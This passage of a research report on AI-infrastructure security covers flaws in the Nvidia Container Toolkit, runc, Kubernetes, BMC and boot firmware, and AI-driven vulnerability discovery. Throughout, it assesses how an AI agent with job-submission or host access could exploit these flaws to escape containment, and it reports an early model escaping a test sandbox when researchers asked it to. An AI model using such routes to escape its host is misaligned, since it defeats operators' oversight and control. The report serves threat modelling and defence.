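Nvidia's first fix was incomplete. Trend Micro studied the new version in October 2024 and found that a specially built container could still reach the host's files. Wiz credits Nvidia's own security team with noticing this, so Trend Micro and Nvidia may have found it independently. Wiz withheld its technical account until Nvidia had dealt with the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 closed it by default, though an operator can reopen it by enabling an optional feature. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 9.0 for this second flaw, but its later article gives 8.3. The 9.0 may be the original flaw's score.

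Two Wiz researchers then found CVE-2025-23266 in a different part of the Toolkit's setup work. They demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, where they earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* dates the report to May 17, 2025, and Nvidia's bulletin to July 15, 59 days later. Wiz published a full account, including a working demonstration, two days after the bulletin. Operators who could not update within those two days could turn off the affected setup step.

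According to the CVE record from MITRE (2025), CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on July 18, 2025. Wiz had explained the flaw only one day earlier. Nvidia rated the required access as "adjacent network" in the same record. The score would have been 8.8 if Nvidia had chosen "local".

Several other Toolkit flaws became public in the same period. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0134* (2024) describes one published in November 2024 that let a container create files on the host without permission. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0136* (2025) describes another published in January 2025.

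The flaw from July 2026 is again a race condition. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* states that it affects versions up to 1.19.0 and may let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) states that Amazon released a fixed package for its Linux distribution 19 days after publication, on July 20. AWS scores the flaw's severity at 8.3 and Red Hat at 8.5. Red Hat assumes that the attacker has an ordinary account, while AWS assumes an attacker who has no account and needs someone else to act, such as by starting a container. An agent that submits its own jobs already has the account that Red Hat assumes and doesn't need the help that AWS assumes.

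Whether an agent can exploit these flaws depends more on its role than on its skill. An agent that can choose or build the image for a GPU job has the access that attacks on the Toolkit require. Code running in a container that somebody else prepared usually lacks that access, because the Toolkit has finished running by the time the code starts.

### What the 37% estimate measures

Wiz estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Ten months earlier, Wiz had estimated "over 35%" for CVE-2024-0132.

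These figures mainly measure how many organizations had the Toolkit somewhere in their cloud accounts, not how slowly they patched it. Each flaw affected almost every version of the Toolkit up to that time, except in some configurations, so almost every installation was vulnerable on the day of publication. The figures don't measure what share of machines had the Toolkit, since one machine may be enough for an environment to count, or how many of those machines ever ran an image from an untrusted source.

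Sources also disagree on whether GPU Operator 25.3.1 is affected. Wiz says it is, but MITRE's record of affected versions ends at 25.3.0, and both SC Media and The Hacker News report that 25.3.1 contains the fix.

### Escapes in runc

The container runtime runc has few recorded flaws, but most are serious. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify 13 of the 16 as escapes. At the time of their count, the project was almost 11 years old and had about 310,000 lines of code, which works out to one or two CVEs a year and about 42 escapes per million lines over its lifetime. The Linux kernel had between 5 and 66 CVEs per million lines, depending on how minor ones were filtered out. The periods and methods differ, but runc's code does not look much safer per line than the kernel's, and it exposes less mainly because it is much smaller.

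Three of the escapes became public together in November 2025. Sarai (2025), one of runc's maintainers, rates each at 7.3 under CVSS 4.0 in his advisory, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. He scored them from the perspective of runc itself and says the scores would probably be much higher for a system such as Kubernetes, which accepts requests over a network. An attacker needs to start a container with custom file system settings or get somebody else to run a malicious image. Two of the three flaws affect every known version of runc, so they were about ten years old when disclosed.

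All three concern the way runc handles special files used to read and change kernel settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace at least three earlier runc flaws, from 2019 and 2023, to the same area. Sarai calls the errors very easy to make, and the runc project warned the developers of other runtimes, two of which, youki and crun, had similar flaws. The developers of a third, LXC, do not treat such escapes as security flaws because, as a matter of policy, they already consider containers insecure unless root inside the container is an ordinary user outside it. Running containers that way would have blocked two of the three runc attacks.

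Software vendors received the advisory on October 16, 20 days before the public did. The fixes took more than 20 patches, which overlapped too much for the project to separate them by flaw. The patches also broke some working systems. The maintainers corrected two of these problems only after sending a version to vendors, so anyone who had prepared that version had to replace it. Ubuntu released its update on November 4 and corrected faults in it on November 24 (*USN-7851-2*, 2025). Problems like these help explain why some operators wait before installing a security fix, and why one distribution declined to add these patches to its older version of runc.

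### Flaws that outlast their fixes

One of the November flaws resulted from an incomplete repair. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces it to a flaw from 2019. Sarai acknowledges that the earlier repair was limited and that the maintainers knew a more advanced attack was possible. They had discussed it at conferences as future work. A broader repair was under way when two people independently reported the flaw.

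Incomplete fixes have occurred throughout this software:

| Software | First CVE | Follow-up CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit | 2024 | 2025 |
| runc | 2019 | 2025 |
| Kubernetes, copying files out of containers | 2019 | 2019 |
| Kubernetes, access tokens in log files | 2019 | 2020 |
| KVM, nested virtualization | 2022 | 2026 |

The years come from the CVE numbers. The incomplete KVM patch also created the later flaw, while the other incomplete patches left part of an old flaw unfixed.

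Incomplete fixes distort measurements of patch latency. The public record shows CVE-2024-0132 as fixed after 25 days. The follow-up CVE became public at least 153 days after Wiz's first report, and only then could most operators learn that they needed another update. In the meantime, a scanner that looked for CVE-2024-0132 would have marked a machine with version 1.16.2 as safe. Nobody knows how many other fixes are incomplete, because a follow-up CVE appears only if someone examines the fix.

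### Kubernetes flaws and old versions

Kubernetes publishes an official list of its CVEs, with a short description of each. Sorting the entries by the part of the software they affect gives a different picture from the totals:

| Year in CVE number | Kubernetes itself | ingress-nginx | Other add-ons and tools | Official total | stack.watch total | stack.watch average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
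| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 2026, part of the year | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 6.8 |

An add-on called ingress-nginx, which directs web traffic from outside the cluster to the right containers, accounts for much of the recent total. The tracking site stack.watch reports quite different numbers, probably because it sorts CVEs by publication date and differs on which software counts as part of Kubernetes. Neither set of numbers is evidence that the software is getting safer or more dangerous.

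The count of zero for Kubernetes itself in 2026 is surprising, because AI tools multiplied the number of known flaws in other software that year. The official list was up to date on August 26, but its newest entry dates from April 10. Kubernetes is written mostly in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in the kernel, but that was also true in 2025. Reports may have been kept off the list until fixes were ready.

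Several of the 2026 flaws in ingress-nginx score 8.8. To exploit them, an attacker needs an account that can set rules for web traffic, a common permission for people who deploy applications. According to Kubernetes, the add-on can by default read every secret in the cluster, meaning the passwords and keys that applications store there. In eight of its 12 CVEs from 2025 and 2026, text from a user ends up in the add-on's configuration. The project released fixes on or around February 2, March 9 and March 19, 2026, so an operator had to install three updates within 45 days to stay current.

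Recorded attacks are rare. CISA's KEV catalog included none of the 50 CVEs recorded for the core Kubernetes code through 2025. But attackers do look for badly protected clusters. Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025) found that new clusters on Microsoft's cloud service faced their first attack attempt within 18 minutes and those on Amazon's within 28. These attempts come from the internet, so they show little about what someone with an account inside a cluster could do.

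Datadog (2025), a company that sells monitoring software, notes that a new version of Kubernetes appears every four months and receives support for one year. A cluster therefore needs an upgrade at least once a year to keep getting fixes. Wiz found that 54% of clusters ran a supported version, up from 42% in its previous report. Some of the other 46% may still get fixes, because some cloud providers support old versions for longer than the Kubernetes project does.

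At the 2023 to 2025 rate, a cluster that stayed on one Kubernetes version for a year after its support ended would miss fixes for only about five flaws in Kubernetes itself, or fewer if some were limited to newer versions or Windows machines. Old clusters often run old add-ons too, and add-ons had as many CVEs as the core over those three years and more than the core in 2025.

### One machine or the whole cluster

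A container escape gives an attacker root on one machine, which exposes every container there and any passwords and keys they hold. The API server decides what runs on all the machines and gives out the secrets, so a flaw that gives an attacker control of it exposes the whole cluster. A flaw in an add-on with access to every secret can have nearly the same effect.

The boundary between a machine and its cluster can fail. Kubernetes restricts each machine's credentials to the work assigned to it, but a 2020 flaw on its official vulnerability list let an attacker with control of one machine gain control of the cluster. Operators can also weaken the boundary by giving containers more access than they need. Wiz tested CVE-2024-0132 at cloud providers and found that at some, the flaw exposed an entire cluster shared by several customers.

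An operator can usually fix a flaw in the orchestrator's API server by upgrading a few control machines, but a fix for runc or the Toolkit has to reach every machine that runs containers. Suppose a cluster has 200 machines and two of them lack such a fix. If the scheduler placed jobs at random, an agent that ran 100 jobs would have about a 63% chance of running on an unpatched machine at least once. A report that 99% of machines were up to date would therefore make the cluster seem safer than it was.

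### Ray, Triton and vLLM

Large AI jobs often use another layer of software on top of the orchestrator. Ray divides a program's work among many machines. Nvidia's Triton and the open-source program vLLM load a model, receive requests and return the output. They don't need root, but an attacker who controlled Triton or vLLM could still read the model's weights in memory and its users' requests.

The evidence on flaws in this software is too thin to estimate a bug density or a typical time to fix. Nvidia announces flaws in its Triton inference server separately from those in its drivers, so they would not appear in the driver totals. In a May 2026 bulletin, reproduced by Vulners, Nvidia told Triton users to install release 26.03 or later. Nvidia numbers these releases by year and month, so the fixes had probably been available for about two months before the announcement. Nvidia has also released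 some driver fixes before announcing the flaws.

Even a complete count of CVEs would be hard to interpret, because developers dispute some of them. Ray's developers, for example, dispute CVE-2023-48022, which concerns the lack of a login for submitting jobs. Ray is designed to run the code that users send it, and its developers expect operators to keep it on a closed network. Attackers have nonetheless taken over Ray clusters that operators left open to the internet. A closed network also does not stop an agent already working inside it from exploiting the missing login, and the same is true of flaws in Nvidia's driver.

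## Server management firmware

Administrators use the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's motherboard, to turn the server on and off remotely, update its firmware and repair a system that no longer starts. In AI datacenters, operators also use BMCs to monitor the temperature and power use of GPUs, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium is a firmware security company that has found many of the recorded BMC flaws.

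### A computer beneath the operating system

A BMC has its own processor and memory. It runs on standby power, which the server's power supply provides whenever it is plugged in, so the BMC keeps working when the server is off.

TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) reports that the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC) is stored on its own flash chip. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the server's disks but not that chip. An attacker who has altered the firmware therefore keeps control after a reinstall, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-12006*. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that altered firmware could remain on a rented physical server when it passed from one customer to the next. Most security software runs on the operating system and cannot monitor the BMC.

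Operators normally keep workloads away from BMCs by putting the BMCs on a separate management network. Cloudflare, which runs datacenters around the world, makes each datacenter's management network accessible only from within that datacenter. For BMCs that still lack a fix, the storage vendor NetApp (2025) advises customers to put a firewall in front of the BMC's network port or unplug it.

These measures do not close a second connection, the internal one between a server and its own BMC. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Eclypsium as saying that attackers could exploit one serious flaw, CVE-2024-54085, through either connection. Code in a virtual machine or an ordinary container normally cannot use the internal connection, but an agent with administrator rights on the physical host may be able to.

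### The MegaRAC flaw of 2025

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. It lets an attacker without an account bypass the BMC's login and take full control of the server. The attacker could then install malware or permanently damage the hardware. AMI scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum, under CVSS 4.0.

Eclypsium found a critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC server management firmware in late 2024 while examining AMI's fix for a similar flaw from 2023, according to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that it is unclear whether the earlier fix was incomplete.

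| Event | Date | Days after AMI published its fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMI reserves a CVE number | November 28, 2024 | −103 |
| Date on HPE's fixed firmware | January 29, 2025 | −41 |
| AMI publishes the flaw and its fix | March 11 | 0 |
| Dates on Asus's fixed firmware | March 12–28 | 1–17 |
| Lenovo releases a fix | April 17 | 37 |
| Gigabyte lists its fixed versions | April 25 | 45 |
| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | June 25 | 106 |
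| Deadline for US federal agencies | July 16 | 127 |
| NetApp releases a fix | July 30 | 141 |

AMI's dates come from the CVE record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025).

HPE's release date is uncertain. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) gives the January date for the firmware of the Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) reports that HPE published its advisory on March 11, while Network World dates the update to March 20. HPE may have built the firmware in January and held it until AMI was ready to publish. If so, AMI had shared its fix with at least one server maker about six weeks before the public learned of the flaw. Asus's dates may also be earlier than its actual releases, since Network World noticed the updates only in the week of April 24.

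CVE-2024-54085 was the first flaw in a baseboard management controller (BMC) to enter CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, according to Eclypsium. CISA (2025) cited evidence of active exploitation but did not describe the attacks. Two months earlier, Network World had reported that nobody had detected any exploitation. Federal agencies had 21 days to apply the fix or other protections, or to stop using the product if neither was available, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. NetApp released its fix two weeks after that deadline.

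### From firmware author to operator

After AMI fixes a bug in its MegaRAC firmware, each server maker adds the fix to its own version, which operators then install.

AMI's step took at least 103 days, because the company must have known of the flaw by the time it reserved a CVE number. The makers' step took 37 days at Lenovo and 141 at NetApp. By comparison, three Linux distributions released fixes for KVM flaws in 2026 3 to 36 days after the fix in the main kernel.

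The revision history of NetApp's advisory shows that the company opened it on March 28 and kept changing the list of affected products until April 23, because it sells many models and only some contained the flawed firmware. On May 15 NetApp decided not to fix the flaw in some older products, so their operators can only isolate or replace them.

Public sources don't show how long operators took to install the fixes. The Hacker News notes that installation requires downtime, which gives operators a reason to wait for planned maintenance. An operator who updated firmware every six months would install a fix about 91 days after it became available, on average. On that schedule, a Lenovo server would get this fix about 128 days after AMI published it, or 231 days after AMI reserved the CVE number.

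Operators may also struggle to tell whether a server has the fix. AMI corrected the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5 of MegaRAC, but server makers use their own version numbers. HPE's fixed version is 1.19, and Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists four fixed versions, including 12.61.35 and 13.06.01. A scanner that compared these with AMI's numbers could misreport whether a server is patched.

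Lists of the companies that use MegaRAC don't reliably show which servers are vulnerable. iTnews' *Vulnerabilities in "lights out" server management firmware* lists Dell, but Dell told customers in 2025 that its systems were unaffected because its servers use its own BMC software. Network World lists Supermicro, but Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) mentions only a different flaw, in the firmware that starts the server. After Eclypsium published earlier MegaRAC flaws, Cloudflare asked Quanta, one of its suppliers, whether Quanta's servers were safe. Only some firmware versions were, so Cloudflare had to test and install another update.

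Some fixes appear to have taken much longer than NetApp's. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in HPE Cloudline CL4150 Gen10 Server* (2025), dated January 6, lists a MegaRAC flaw that Eclypsium had made public about 25 months earlier, in December 2022. HPE may have released its fix before the January listing.

### Supermicro's repeated fixes

Three times in about a year, Supermicro had to repair flaws in how its BMC checks that new firmware is genuine.

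| Published | CVE number | CVSS score | Relation to earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | – | First flaw |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | 7.2 | January fix was incomplete |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | 7.2 | Similar flaw in other products |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | 7.2 | September fixes were incomplete |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | 7.2 | September fixes were incomplete |

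A researcher at Nvidia found the first flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*. The firmware security company Binarly found the other four and describes the series in *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026). Supermicro knew of no attacks that used the September flaws or those from January 2026.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC to exploit the four flaws that have CVSS scores. Without that requirement, the formula would give 9.8 instead of 7.2. The flaws matter mainly because they can make an attacker's control of the BMC permanent. SecurityWeek reports that one of the September flaws can also defeat a hardware feature meant to verify the firmware.

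Customers can go months without knowing that a fix is incomplete. CVE-2025-7937 was published on September 16, 2025 (GCVE, 2025). Supermicro reserved the number for CVE-2025-12007 on October 21, so it knew of a further problem within 35 days. That record became public 87 days later, on January 16, 2026 (GCVE, 2026). An operator who installed every update promptly would have had a flawed check throughout the year.

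In a January 2026 advisory, Supermicro listed fixes for more than 100 motherboard models, under nine different version numbers. It was still testing the affected products at the time. Operators of some boards have to install an intermediate version before the fixed one.

### Surveys of exposed controllers

Most surveys count BMCs that answer from the public internet, where they should not be reachable at all.

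Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reported more than 1,000 exposed MegaRAC controllers in June 2025. The count came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and did not show how many controllers still lacked AMI's fix.

The datacenter security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet that offer IPMI, a management protocol more than 20 years old (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). About two-thirds of them (24,650) had a flaw published in 2013. That share is a poor measure of outdated firmware, because the flaw is in the protocol's login procedure, so a BMC with current firmware can still have it.

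In August 2026 the security company runZero reported 86,000 BMCs on the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The internet count is more than twice Lava's, probably because Lava counted only controllers that offered IPMI. RunZero sells software that lists the devices on a company's network, so the internal devices may mostly belong to its customers.

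None of these surveys randomly sampled all BMCs, so they cannot be used to estimate the share that is exposed or outdated. They also provide little evidence about a well-run AI datacenter, whose BMCs would not be reachable from the internet. An agent with accounts inside the datacenter starts closer to the management network, and only runZero's internal count approximates that situation.

### Boot firmware, microcode and GPU firmware

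Fixes for a server's other firmware often reach it in a similar way. Boot firmware (UEFI or BIOS) starts the server before the operating system loads. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw with a severity of 9.5 in boot firmware that most server makers use, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) describes the flaw as a memory error and reports that an exploit is circulating.

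Each maker has to work out which of its models contain such a flaw. Lenovo revised one of its boot firmware advisories, *Multi-vendor BIOS Security Vulnerabilities (November, 2024)* (2024), about 18 times in 107 days, mostly to update the list of affected products. An operator who read it only on the first day could have missed that some of its servers were affected.

Microcode is low-level instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out a program's commands. The processor loses any microcode update when the power goes off, so the boot firmware or the operating system has to load it again at each start. Updates that the operating system can load may arrive with ordinary software packages, but some have to come with the boot firmware, which means waiting for the server maker to release a new version.

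CVE-2024-56161 is a flaw in how some AMD processors check that microcode is genuine. Its number indicates that it had been identified by the end of 2024. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Certain HPE Cray Servers Using Certain AMD EPYC Processors* (2025) lists it for HPE's servers on July 15, 2025, at least 196 days later. This gap is only a rough guide to patch delay, because it covers one server line and HPE may have had a fix ready earlier.

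Nvidia supplies much of its GPU firmware with the driver, which loads it onto the card at startup, so operators get fixes to this firmware only when they update the driver. The card stores the rest permanently, and that part needs its own update. Nvidia counts firmware flaws together with other driver flaws in its driver bulletins, which makes it hard to calculate a separate discovery rate or update time for GPU firmware.

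### Why firmware has few recorded flaws

BMC firmware is a complete system, usually with a Linux kernel, a web server and the maker's own management programs. The short list of BMC flaws is not good evidence that this code is unusually safe.

Most makers keep their code closed, and the history of AMI's MegaRAC suggests how much this limits the discovery of flaws. Eclypsium began studying MegaRAC in August 2022, after some of AMI's software leaked onto the internet. It has since found at least eight flaws, which were already there before the leak. Eclypsium acknowledges that the leaked material, which included source code, made much of the research possible.

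Few people look for flaws in server management firmware, even now. Eclypsium and Binarly account for most of the flaws described above, so one company's choice of which product to test can determine which server maker appears to have the worst firmware. When runZero examined BMCs from several makers in 2026, it reported more than a dozen new flaws at once. Open-sourcing the code does not solve the problem unless enough people test it. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws that runZero had found in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative.

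Testing firmware also takes special equipment. A researcher can run thousands of copies of the Linux kernel in virtual machines, but BMC firmware depends on the sensors, chips and connections of a particular motherboard. Emulators reproduce only some of these, so researchers often need the server itself, and few have a spare AI server to risk. A failed test can leave the server unable to start until someone rewrites its flash chip with a hardware programmer.

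## Vulnerability discovery by AI models

The short record of firmware flaws shows how much the number of known flaws depends on who is looking. In 2026, AI models made flaws much easier to find, at least in software that the models can read and run on an ordinary machine. More flaws are therefore being reported and fewer remain latent, but software becomes safer only if developers fix what the models find.

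### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, but did not release the model to the public.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe about a month of testing at Anthropic:

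| Code searched | Amount of searching | Cost | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings; the worst, 27 years old, lets an attacker crash a machine remotely |
| FFmpeg, a widely used video library | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several flaws, one of them 16 years old |
| About 1,000 open-source code collections | One run on each of about 7,000 entry points | – | 595 minor crashes, a handful of worse ones, and full control of ten programs |

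Across all the runs, the average cost per finding was up to $500, assuming "several dozen" findings means about 40. This excludes the time people spent checking them. The run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the average is a better guide because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because testing tools can confirm these automatically. The results are less informative about other kinds of flaw, such as the missing permission checks in Nvidia's driver.

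Reviewers hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports. They gave 89% the same severity rating as the model did, and 98% a rating within one level. Maintainers have agreed with the model much less often. Among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers may know better whether an attacker could reach the flawed code, so the reviewers' agreement with the model is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws are.

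When Anthropic published the results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Anthropic therefore kept the details of the rest private, so outsiders could not check them. For some of these flaws, it published a digital fingerprint of its report, which will let it prove later that it had the report in April.

### A flaw in a virtual machine monitor

One of the private findings was in a virtual machine monitor (an engine like Cloud Hypervisor). Its developers wrote it in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent memory errors, but a program that works directly with hardware still needs some sections without that protection. The flaw was in one of those sections, and it let a guest write to memory outside its own area, in the monitor's process on the host. Carlini and colleagues say that crashing the host this way would be easy, but the model did not produce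 a working exploit.

As of July, Anthropic had not named the program in its post. The most likely candidate is Firecracker, which is written in the memory-safe language Rust. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's results, describes the same kind of error in Firecracker and credits Anthropic with reporting it. Anthropic (2026) also lists this CVE on its public dashboard of findings. However, Anthropic has not confirmed that the program is Firecracker, and its post described the flaw as unpatched on the day AWS announced fixed versions. Anthropic may have written the post before the fix came out.

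If the match is right, the flaw affects few systems. An attacker needs root access in the guest, and the operator must have turned on an optional setting. Running code on the host requires further conditions. AWS says that none of its services were affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) gives scores of 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3.

Anthropic's dashboard also lists a file-handling flaw in runc and two memory errors in the Linux kernel that can give a local user administrator rights. Its models have thus found flaws in at least three layers that can separate an AI agent from its host. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped a test sandbox when researchers asked it to try, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

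### A better model or more searching

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a clear improvement by Mythos Preview only in exploit writing. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's own tests also showed an improvement in exploit writing. Given known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. That test left out the browser's sandbox.

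The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs from 21 organizations, including Linux, Nvidia, AMD and VMware. The monthly count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. The startup AISLE says even small open models recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented. This is limited support for that possibility, because recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole project.

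Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the CyberGym benchmark as a test of finding vulnerabilities and reports that models' scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Epoch AI, however, the benchmark gives models a description of each flaw and asks them to trigger it, so the scores do not settle how well models find flaws without a description.

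Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity, both of which save people time. Garrity's later comparison with maintainers' ratings casts some doubt on the advantage in judging severity.

If higher spending caused most of the increase, attackers could find more flaws by spending more on an older model, without needing the newest one.

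### The backlog of unfixed reports

Anthropic's dashboard shows how far its findings in open-source software had progressed by November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
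| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

To get around this bottleneck, Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. The results were poor at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports that its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had analyzed by November 6, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described low-severity ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the other nine were still awaiting assessment. Curl is not typical, because developers had already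 searched it heavily for flaws. The fewer real flaws a program has left, the larger the share of reports that will be false alarms.

VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the list behind the dashboard, far fewer than Anthropic's figure of 629. Poireault reports another 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 include only those whose ledger status is "fixed".

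The larger figure is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself had found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. It also criticized the project for adding only 15 fixes between September and November, but the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Fixing continued, but the ledger's status labels were a poor measure of it.

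Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog grew quickly:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from Openwall (2026), which quotes the dashboard. Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms, so the work would take less time.

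Most of these flaws are zero-days that Anthropic and the maintainers know about. Anthropic said in April that it would publish details of the flaws mentioned in its post within 135 days of reporting them. If it applied that limit to the whole backlog, it would have to publish many unfixed flaws. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company change its deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Waiting is also risky, because other people may find the same flaws.

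Some maintainers have stopped handling minor flaws in private. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, according to KIberblick, so anyone can read about those flaws before a fix exists.

Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 4,458 unpatched reports concern software that isolates AI models.

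### More than 100,000 CVEs in a year

VulnCheck credits AI with most of the rise in CVEs to more than 100,000 by mid-November, but Anthropic's findings account for little of it directly. The 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic were about 0.5% of the 93,450 that VulnCheck had counted by November 9. The 442 exclude flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed without crediting Anthropic.

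VulnCheck's count of 93,450 is hard to reconcile with the 100,222 reported four days later. At the year's average of about 300 a day, the count would have grown by only about 1,200 in that time. The two counts may be based on different rules, or a large batch may have arrived between them.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. Even at a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles. At 1.4%, 100,000 CVEs would include about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with about 670 for the 48,150 CVEs of 2025.

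Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. At the usual share, they would have exploited about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time. The lower share could also reflect the type of software Anthropic searched. Many of its CVEs were only a few months old, so attackers had had little time to exploit them.

### Sparse or dense

Whether this searching makes software safer depends partly on how many flaws there are. In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security expert Dan Geer considered whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question raised by Bruce Schneier, another security expert. Removing one flaw noticeably improves a program that has six, but not one that has 6,000. Geer proposed that the US government buy flaws by offering ten times any competing bid, then publish them all. This could work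 only if flaws are sparse, because otherwise the supply would never run out.

Eric Rescorla had already made a pessimistic case in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Publishing a flaw does some harm, because attackers can use it against machines that lack the fix. The benefit depends on how likely attackers were to find the same flaw on their own. If there are a great many flaws, attackers are unlikely to find any particular one, and fixing it barely reduces the number left. Rescorla studied how the rate of flaw reports changed as several operating systems aged. The data could not rule out a constant rate, so they gave no good evidence that the flaws were running out.

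Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years and worked out when each flaw had entered the code, so they could track flaws in the original code separately from those added later. Reports of flaws in the original code became significantly less frequent, as one would expect if fewer were left to find. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years.

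In a 2014 article for *The Atlantic*, Schneier argued that software flaws are plentiful but not equally easy to find. Fixing them one at a time does little, because different searchers will mostly find different flaws, though several people are likely to find the easiest ones at about the same time. But tools that remove whole classes of flaw can make software much safer.

Two equally thorough searches of the same code could help settle the matter. Suppose the code contains N flaws, a search has probability p of finding each one, and developers fix everything from the first search before the second begins. On average:

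first search = pN

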